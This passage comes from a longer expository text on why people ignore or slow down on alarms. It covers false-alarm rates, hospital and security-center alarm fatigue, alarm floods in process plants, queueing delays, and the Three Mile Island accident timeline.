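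A detector that is dependable where faults are common can be nearly useless where they are rare. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used a simulated quality-control alarm with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. They changed only the share of faulty containers, from about 5 to 82 percent, and the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct) rose from 10 to 90 percent.

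### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors measure something, such as temperature or heart rate, and raise an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The next table shows this tradeoff for the detector above, assuming the measurements of real and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | False alarms in 100,000 cases | Real cases missed, out of 100 | Positive predictive value |
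|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4,995 | 0.1 | 2% |
| As above | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Strict | 100 | 6 | 49% |
| Very strict | 10 | 18 | 89% |

Only a better detector, one that separates the two curves further, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a positive predictive value of 9 percent, answering an alarm is worthwhile if ignoring a real event does at least ten times as much harm as answering a false alarm. For a fire or cardiac arrest, the ratio is far higher than ten, so designers of safety systems tend to prefer loose thresholds.

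That reasoning assumes that somebody answers every alarm. If people answered only 60 percent of alarms at the 9 percent setting but 95 percent at the strict setting, they would deal with 59 of the 100 real cases at the 9 percent setting and 89 at the strict one. These rates are invented, but they show how a detector that misses fewer events can still leave more events unanswered.

### The cry-wolf effect

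People often respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Experimenters told participants to expect an electric shock and then called it off, and the participants showed less fear at the next threat.

Later experiments measured responses instead of fear. Manzey and colleagues summarize two from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people responded promptly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25 percent were. Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most participants matched their response rate roughly to the percentage of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. Only about 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none.

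Probability matching, which here means answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 30 percent of alarms are true and a person answers 30 percent of them at random, 58 percent of the decisions will be right (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Ignoring every alarm would make 70 percent of the decisions right but would miss every real event, while answering every alarm would catch all the real events.

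In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in two blocks of about 13 minutes. While ordering chemicals, they had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back for rework. They could not check the alarm, and they lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. By the second block, students whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true at least 70 percent of the time answered nearly all.

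For 35 of the students, at most half of the alarms were true. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring the alarms made sense under the experiment's scoring and left more time for ordering chemicals. The same habit would be dangerous in a refinery, where missing a true alarm can kill people.

### Compliance and reliance

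Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. The operator at Texas City showed reliance when an alarm's silence seemed to support a wrong diagnosis.

In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this. When at least 86 percent of the "all clear" signals were correct, every student left alone at least nine in ten of the containers marked "all clear", regardless of how many false alarms there had been. But when only 41 percent were correct, two of the ten students treated nearly every "all clear" as an alarm. Other experiments have found that false alarms also weaken reliance, so the two effects may not be fully separate.

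When faults are rare, supervisors are encouraged to rely on a detector's silence. In the example of the 99 percent detector, there is no fault in 98,901 of the 98,902 cases where it stays silent, so a supervisor has almost no reason to look for one it has missed. When the detector does miss a fault, the supervisor can't respond until something else reveals it.

### Adjustment, fatigue and vigilance

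People stop responding to alarms for different reasons, though "alarm fatigue" is often used for all of them. Someone who has learned that an alarm is usually false may sensibly put other work first. Someone worn down by constant noise may stop noticing alarms they would want to answer. Vigilance also declines during a long watch for rare signals, even if every signal is real. A more accurate detector should help most with the first problem, a quieter workplace with the second, and shorter watches with the third.

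Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested whether a low share of important alarms makes them harder to spot. They asked 45 people to sort scrolling messages into four target alarms and everything else. Detection did not differ significantly whether 2, 6 or 10 percent of the messages were targets. People did worse when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every 4 or 8 seconds.

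These participants had to classify every message, whereas Manzey's students could ignore alarms. The comparison suggests that false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond more than their ability to recognize a real alarm. But Stanton and colleagues had only five people in each of nine groups, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Alarms in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every patient-monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every 8 minutes.

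Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances with the recorded signals and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms because several electrodes picked up only a weak heart signal. Among the other patients' alarms, at least about 80 percent were still false.

The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97 percent for one type of slow heart rhythm, so nurses have good reason to respond faster to some alarms than to others.

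A true alarm may also need no action. The annotators confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9 percent of alarms were actionable, compared with 1.0 percent on a general ward.

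The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They counted entering the room or looking through a window or door as a response. They grouped the response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Recent non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Median response | 95th percentile |
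|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 25.1 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 26.0 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 33.1 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 28.9 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 63.2 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 69.5 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed but the slowest responses took more than twice as long, so the median alone would not have shown the slowdown.

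The pattern fits alarm fatigue but does not prove it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse who has seen a child's sensor slip 80 times also has good reason to expect another slip. The alert on the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse's past experience with the patient was often the best available guide.

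A follow-up study by Bonafide's group suggests that adjustment partly explains nurses' response times. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to all alarms but less than one minute for actionable ones. They responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms. The average for actionable alarms probably rests on few cases because such alarms are so rare. Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which fits fatigue or declining vigilance better than adjustment. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of patients per nurse also affected response times.

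*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and found a similar difference between urgent and less urgent alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the less severe ones. The researchers estimated that 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second.

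Staff under pressure therefore seem to keep up their response to the most urgent alarms and let the others wait. But confirming an alarm takes only a button press, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true. The 11 seconds correspond to the "accept" stage of Stanton's model, not to a decision about the patient.

### Reducing the number of alarms

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. Adjusting the alarm limits to each patient is safer. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute while the monitor's limit was set at 130. That limit and a known irregular rhythm together triggered 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

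*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, an August 2026 review of nine studies, reports one in which hospital staff adjusted heart and breathing alarm limits by 15 percent. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43 percent without harm to patient safety. A reduction of that size makes a ward much quieter, but each remaining alarm is only slightly more likely to be actionable. If 1 alarm in 100 were actionable, removing 43 percent of the others would raise the share to only 1.7 percent. Nurses who respond according to how often alarms matter would have little reason to change their habits.

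Monitors can also wait before sounding an alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, and 87 percent of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of these alarms, but it would also have left 30 seconds less to respond to every real emergency. For some alarms, a delay has no drawback. Drew and colleagues found that 91 percent of alarms for one sign of poor blood supply to the heart lasted no more than a minute, and doctors count that sign only if it lasts at least a minute.

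Evidence that such measures speed up responses is limited. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses given a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group. Their response times also improved, but the reported comparison is with their own earlier times, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) found benefits among anesthesia staff at a single site, also by comparing results before and after the change.

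Removing alarms can even slow people down. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1989 study of a control-room display that hid 80 percent of alarms. Operators using it made more control actions and took longer to bring the situation under control. They may have needed the hidden alarms to follow how the disturbance was developing.

### Security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that monitors an organization's computers for attacks. Security tools produce alerts, other software combines some of them into alarms, and analysts decide which to pursue. This last step is called triage.

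In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

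Part of the disagreement is about what counts as false. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that most of these alarms were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detected its target but the activity was legitimate. A tool might flag an old version of Java that a company has chosen to keep. One customer sold a type of table whose name matched a command used in database attacks, so each sale set off an alarm. These alarms resemble the hospital alarms that are true but need no action. A stricter threshold does little to reduce them because the tool lacks information about the organization.

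The difference in definitions may also help explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues reached the contrary conclusion that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

Analysts could not read every alert. Some survey respondents worked in centers with more than 100,000 alerts a day and fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts each working an eight-hour shift every day without a break would have less than 6 seconds per alert. Software therefore has to filter out most alerts, and how many attacks get through depends on the filter as well as the analyst.

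The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target shows that people can notice an alarm and still not act on it. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody responded. The tool could have deleted the malware itself, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centers avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore delay defense both by making analysts skeptical and by making organizations require human approval.

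The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of triage. In a center where nine alarms in ten are false, an analyst who closed every alarm unread would be right 90 percent of the time and miss every attack. The share of real attacks that analysts catch, and how quickly they catch them, would be better measures of the protection they provide.

Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell security products. In a 2022 vendor survey reported by Security Magazine, 79 percent of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, and 62 percent said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey by the vendor Vectra in which practitioners blamed false alarms for burnout. Both surveys record opinions, and their sponsors benefit if customers are unhappy with existing tools.

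### Why controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks for 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true ones or miss more of them, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

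The researchers had expected a different result. In their journal article on this work, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), they note that the cry-wolf effect had been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had also found that student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms.

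One possible explanation is that 53 percent of the controllers' alerts were true, well above the level at which Getty's participants began to slow down. Hospital alarms are usually much less reliable, and some air traffic alerts are too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 percent of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system as false. Response times to alerts this unreliable would be a harder test of whether controllers resist the cry-wolf effect.

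The controllers' work probably helped too, because they were already watching the aircraft. They often already knew what an alert was about and could judge it by glancing at the radar, whereas a nurse in the corridor has to walk to the room to check an alarm. The comparison covered only five facilities, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

### Whether quick checks restore response

Manzey and colleagues' later experiments tested the value of checking by letting students open a display that always showed whether a container was faulty. The table describes what the students did when only 10 percent of alarms were true.

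| Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| No check possible | One | Ignore it |
| About 8 s | One | Check it |
| About 14 s | One | Check it |
| About 8 s | Two | Ignore it |

When checking an alarm took 8 seconds and students had one other task, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms, even though nine checks in ten only confirmed that the alarm was false. Nearly doubling the length of the check made little difference. Adding a second task besides the alarms brought the effect back for the least reliable alarms, though students still checked most alarms when 30 percent were true.

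In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students with the 8-second check completed about 19 percent fewer chemical orders than those who had no way to check. The sessions were short and the check was never wrong, so the results probably overstate how well checking would work over a full shift.

The claim that quick checks restore response therefore holds when checks are accurate and people have time for them. With the 99 percent detector, a supervisor faces 11 alarms for every real event. Checking them would take about a minute and a half per event at 8 seconds each, but 55 minutes at 5 minutes each, which searching computer logs could easily take. Each check also uses part of the time budget, so a driver with 10 seconds to take over cannot spend 8 of them checking whether the request is justified.

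When people cannot check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response if more than half of the alarms are true. If fewer are true and a miss would be disastrous, they recommend a binding rule to act on every alarm, just as pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system's commands to climb or descend. Such a rule saves the time people would spend judging the alarm, but they then act on false alarms as promptly as true ones.

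## Alarm floods and how many alarms an operator can handle

Even if every alarm is true, an operator may get more alarms than one person can answer. The equipment in a refinery or chemical plant is connected, so a fault in one place soon disturbs temperatures, pressures and levels elsewhere, and each disturbance can set off its own alarm.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, simulated a refinery tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A pump returns cooled liquid to the top of the tower. When the pump starts to fail, the alarms follow in a chain:

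1. Less cooled liquid reaches the tower, so the top gets too hot.
2. The liquid collects in the drum that feeds the pump, and the level there gets too high.
3. The heat spreads down the tower and sets off four more temperature alarms.
4. Less vapor condenses, so the liquid at the bottom of the tower runs low.
5. Vapor builds up and the pressure gets too high.

By the end, all eight readings with alarms have triggered them. Every alarm is accurate, but only the pump needs repair. The alarms also don't always show which fault caused them. In the same simulation, a loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser set off the same alarms in the same order, and no other reading could distinguish them.

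A whole plant has many such units, so a flood can include hundreds of alarms. In 1994, two operators at the Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before an explosion. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant that normally had 300 to 400 alarms a day but had 8,500 during one incident, about 12 a minute.

### Benchmarks for alarm rates

Most plants take their alarm targets from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, or ISA-18.2, a standard by the International Society of Automation. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the main figures in alarms per operator per ten minutes.

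| Situation | EEMUA 191 (1999) | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| Upset | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 in any ten minutes |

According to *Control Room Management* (Maynard, 2012), the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for pipelines similarly treats about 150 alarms a day (roughly one every ten minutes) as very likely to be acceptable and about 300 (roughly two every ten minutes) as the most an operator can manage. Under guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five.

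Many plants miss the targets even in normal operation. Chemical Processing cites a survey of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and a British government study that found five.

The benchmarks are based on little experimental work. EEMUA drew its guide, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024), largely from a report for the British safety regulator, and ISA adopted similar values. About a decade after the guide's first edition, the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test whether the numbers were right.

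### The Center for Operator Performance experiment

In the first phase, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 students ran a simulated pipeline at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Response times did not differ between the four lower rates but were significantly longer at 20 alarms. Responses therefore began to slow somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes, close to the rate at which a flood officially begins. Nothing in the results supports the much lower target for normal operation.

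*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in its second phase, each in a series of one-hour runs. Alarms arrived at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per ten minutes. Five percent were high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. Operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, alarms began to queue, and operators kept up with the more important ones by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

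Buddaraju measured how long operators took to acknowledge each alarm, how long they took to respond and whether the response was correct. "Handling" an alarm therefore meant answering that one alarm, not finding the fault behind a group of them, which is the harder task in a real flood. The operators also had no other work to do.

The study did not fully separate the effect of alarm rate from that of display type. At the lowest rate, operators saw only a chronological list, and at the highest rate, only a display that grouped alarms by priority. At the rates where operators used both, they responded slightly faster with the grouped display, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the grouped display helped at all, comparing the lowest and highest rates understates how much the higher rate slowed people down.

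At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 780 seconds to handle, but ten minutes is only 600 seconds. An operator could finish 23 of them and would fall about seven further behind every ten minutes. If operators had kept to 19 seconds per alarm, all 30 would have taken 570 seconds, just within the ten minutes.

Chemical Processing calls the EEMUA and ISA targets conservative based on these results. That is fair for an operator who only answers alarms. At Texas City, however, routine work on the operator's three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. That leaves about 75 seconds in every ten minutes, enough to answer three or four alarms at the speeds in the experiment. For such an operator, EEMUA's view that two alarms are manageable and five are probably too many looks about right.

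The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At 10 alarms per ten minutes the two groups were about equally fast, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Assessing operators only at low alarm rates will therefore not show this benefit of experience.

### Why alarms wait before the operator is fully busy

The sum above suggests that an operator is safe as long as the work fits into the time. In practice alarms start to wait well before that point, because they don't arrive at even intervals. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay:

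*T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*)

*T* is the average time from an alarm's arrival until the operator has finished with it, *s* is the average time the operator works on one alarm, and *ρ* is utilization, the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. Utilization is the arrival rate multiplied by *s*. With 20 seconds of work per alarm, the formula gives these results:

| Alarms per ten minutes | Utilization | Average time until dealt with |
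|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 21 s |
| 10 | 33% | 30 s |
| 15 | 50% | 40 s |
| 20 | 67% | 60 s |
| 24 | 80% | 100 s |
| 27 | 90% | 200 s |
| 29 | 97% | 600 s |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Two extra alarms make almost no difference to the delay on a quiet day, but going from 27 to 29 triples it. If five alarms arrive at once and bring 100 seconds of work, an operator who is 50 percent busy with other alarms has half their time left for the backlog and clears it in 200 seconds. An operator who is 90 percent busy has only a tenth of their time left and needs 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. By then another cluster has probably arrived. Idle time between clusters doesn't help, because operators can't answer alarms before they sound.

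If the operator takes alarms in order of arrival, one in 20 takes more than three times the average. At 20 alarms per ten minutes, where the average is 60 seconds, that is more than three minutes. The whole delay counts against the time budget.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently and at random, that one person handles them one at a time and skips none, that most take little work and a few take a lot, and that the rate stays the same for a long time. If every alarm took exactly 20 seconds, the waiting would be half as long, and the average at 20 alarms per ten minutes would be 40 seconds instead of 60. In a real flood, delays are longer than the formula predicts, because one fault sets off alarms in bursts and operators slow down as the load rises. Operators also take urgent alarms first, which shifts the delay to the others. The formula is best used to estimate the load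 at which delays become a problem, for alarms or for anything else that one person must answer in turn, such as requests for approval.

The 780 seconds are right only if operators spent the whole 26 seconds working on each alarm, which is uncertain. If the experiment measured the time from when the alarm appeared, the 26 seconds include waiting. The formula then gives about 11 seconds of work per alarm, with the operator busy 57 percent of the time and short queues that clear. Chemical Processing attributes the queue to operators spending more time assessing new alarms, which fits better with 26 seconds of work per alarm.

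### Sorting and grouping alarms

A display that groups alarms by priority shortened the students' response times in the first phase at Louisiana State. Although 80 percent of the professionals preferred this display, it did not significantly help them, possibly because they had few high-priority alarms to find. They had only one or two in ten minutes at a rate of 30 alarms per ten minutes, while the students had about three at a rate of 10, a third of their alarms. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, later found shorter response times with a revised version of the grouped display.

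Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, gave 24 certified operators either the usual alarm list or an "alarm tracker", which shows alarms as icons along a timeline. Operators who used the tracker with a formal strategy of working by equipment area responded to more events and made fewer false responses than operators with the list. The strategy may have helped as much as the display. Working by area makes sense in a flood because alarms that share a cause often come from the same part of the plant.

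The largest recent test is by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had plain alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms colored by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested what to do. In the hardest of three scenarios, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

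Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

| Support | No flood, medium difficulty (Bayesian network) | Flood (Bayesian network) | Flood (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritized alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
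| Prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 91% | 31% | 45% |

In both models, the group with plain alarms did worst in the flood, but the other three groups rank in opposite orders. In direct comparisons, the group with prioritized alarms and paper procedures failed significantly less often than the group with plain alarms. The number of alarms in the flood did not differ significantly between these two groups, so the colors probably helped by showing people which alarms mattered. Neither moving the procedures to the screen nor adding the AI made a significant difference to failures in the flood.

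In the flood scenario, the group with prioritized alarms also kept the plant under control for longer. Amazu and colleagues called this duration the "response time" in that scenario, so a longer one was better. Prioritization did not make people react significantly sooner in any of the three scenarios, judging by when they switched the relevant control from automatic to manual.

The AI did speed up reactions and recovery in the two scenarios without a flood. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some participants stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the on-screen procedures. They also found that people struggle to ignore alarms even when told to. In the flood scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, and none did.

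### Showing fewer alarms, or showing them sooner

Software can hide unimportant alarms if operators can't ignore them. Brookhaven National Laboratory tested this for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Six two-person crews of professional operators each ran 16 trials in a full simulator in Norway. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about 50 percent, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about 75 percent.

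The operators preferred the largest cut in alarms and did not miss any important information, but their performance hardly changed. Every crew detected and dealt with every disturbance even with no alarms removed, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers concluded that the effects really were small, because the crews had plenty of other information and changed where they looked for it. Six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the result may not apply to a plant with poorer displays or a single operator.

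Adhitya and colleagues tried giving alarms earlier instead. Their software predicted each alarm an average of 28 seconds before it was due, and 61 chemical engineering students had to name the fault. With the predictions, the average time to a diagnosis fell from 144 to 124 seconds. Accuracy did not improve. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 with the predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could be chance. Among the weakest third of the students, the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with the predictions. The predictions gave people the same information sooner, which is little use to someone who can't interpret it.

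### Automating the response

During an upset, an operator has to act as well as read alarms, and sometimes the actions take more of the time. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. In a simulator, a refrigeration compressor shut down, and the operator had to isolate that part of the plant. The operator also had to discover that one valve had stayed open although the screen showed it as closed.

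The researchers tested two changes. "Smart" alarms, which take the state of the plant into account, cut the number of alarms from about 250 to about 5. Automating the standard response cut the operator's control actions from about 120 to about 8. The researchers measured how much gas the plant flared (burned off) before the operator found the faulty valve.

| Remedy | Operator's workload | Gas flared |
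|---|---|---|
| Smart alarms | Lower | About the same |
| Automated response | Lower | Lower |

Removing 98 percent of the alarms made the work feel easier but did not reduce flaring, perhaps because the operator still had about 120 actions to take. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), the journal article on the test, describes three alarm designs instead of two. It likewise reports that smart alarms lowered workload, and that automation both lowered workload and improved performance.

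The comparison favors automation somewhat. The plant had used the automated response for about 20 years, while the five-alarm design was new to the operators. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, which they would not know during normal work. Engineers could automate the response only because a compressor shutdown is a known emergency with a written procedure, and operators still had to find the faulty valve themselves.

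## Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and the 2003 blackout

Unlike the operators in the ethylene test, those at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven had no warning that a valve would fail. At both plants, they worked for hours with a valve that was not in the position their panel showed. In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, the operators' alarm system had stopped working without their knowing. Investigators timed many of the events to the minute, which makes it possible to separate how long people took to notice trouble from how long they took to understand it.

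### Three Mile Island, 1979

Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure, and 8 seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Its fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay and needed cooling water. The relief valve should have closed 5 seconds after the shutdown, but it stuck open and the water began to escape.

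A light on the control panel went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed.

| Time since the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13 s | Relief valve sticks open | Light goes off; operators start a pump to add water |
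| 2 min | Emergency pumps start by themselves | Water level in the pressurizer is rising |
| About 4½ min | Water is still escaping through the relief valve | Operator stops one emergency pump and cuts back the other |
| 5½ min | Water in the reactor starts to boil | Level rises further |
| 8 min | Steam generators have been dry for 6 minutes | Operator finds two closed valves in the backup water supply and opens them |
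| 10 min | Escaped water collects under the reactor | Alarm for high water in the sump |
| About 1 h 15 min to 1 h 40 min | Steam makes the main cooling pumps shake | Operators stop all four pumps |
| 2 h 22 min | Part of the core is above water | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
| About 3 h 20 min | Much of the core has overheated | Operators turn the emergency pumps back up |

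The crew noticed the trouble immediately. One operator was checking the backup water pumps 14 seconds after the main pumps stopped, but missed two lights showing that the valves beyond those pumps were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

The operators' most damaging response was also one of their quickest. The water level in the pressurizer was rising because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped. Once the steam generators had boiled dry, the water also heated up and expanded, which raised the level further. The operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a full one makes pressure hard to control. They took the high level to mean there was too much water and cut the emergency flow from about 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. About a minute later the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into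 the pressurizer, which seemed to confirm their view.

In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, an average of 320 per minute. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times that amount at full flow, but the reduced flow could replace less than a third of it. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps at full flow.

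### Why the diagnosis took more than two hours

The operators had other evidence of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor later recalled readings of about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe was often close to 200°F because a valve leaked slightly, and the supervisor expected it to stay hot for a while after the relief valve had opened.

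That explanation was reasonable in the first minutes, when the pipe would have been hot either way. It became less plausible with time, because a pipe below a closed valve should have cooled. To notice this, someone had to recheck a reading the crew had already explained. The sump alarm was harder to explain away. About half an hour after it sounded, the operators responded by switching off the sump pumps, because they did not know where the water was coming from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building.

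The alarms gave little help. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the President's Commission found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed alarms fell behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

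At 6:22 a.m. someone finally closed the backup valve, known as the block valve. Accounts differ on why. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and the same operator also said the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the last account is right, the crew stopped the leak without having diagnosed it. They waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up, which suggests they still did not know how little water the reactor held.

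By then the crew had run out of time. Some of the metal tubes around the fuel had probably burst by about 6 a.m., and by 6:15 the water was below the top of the core. The crew therefore had a little under two hours to close the valve or restore the flow, either of which takes moments once someone has decided to do it.

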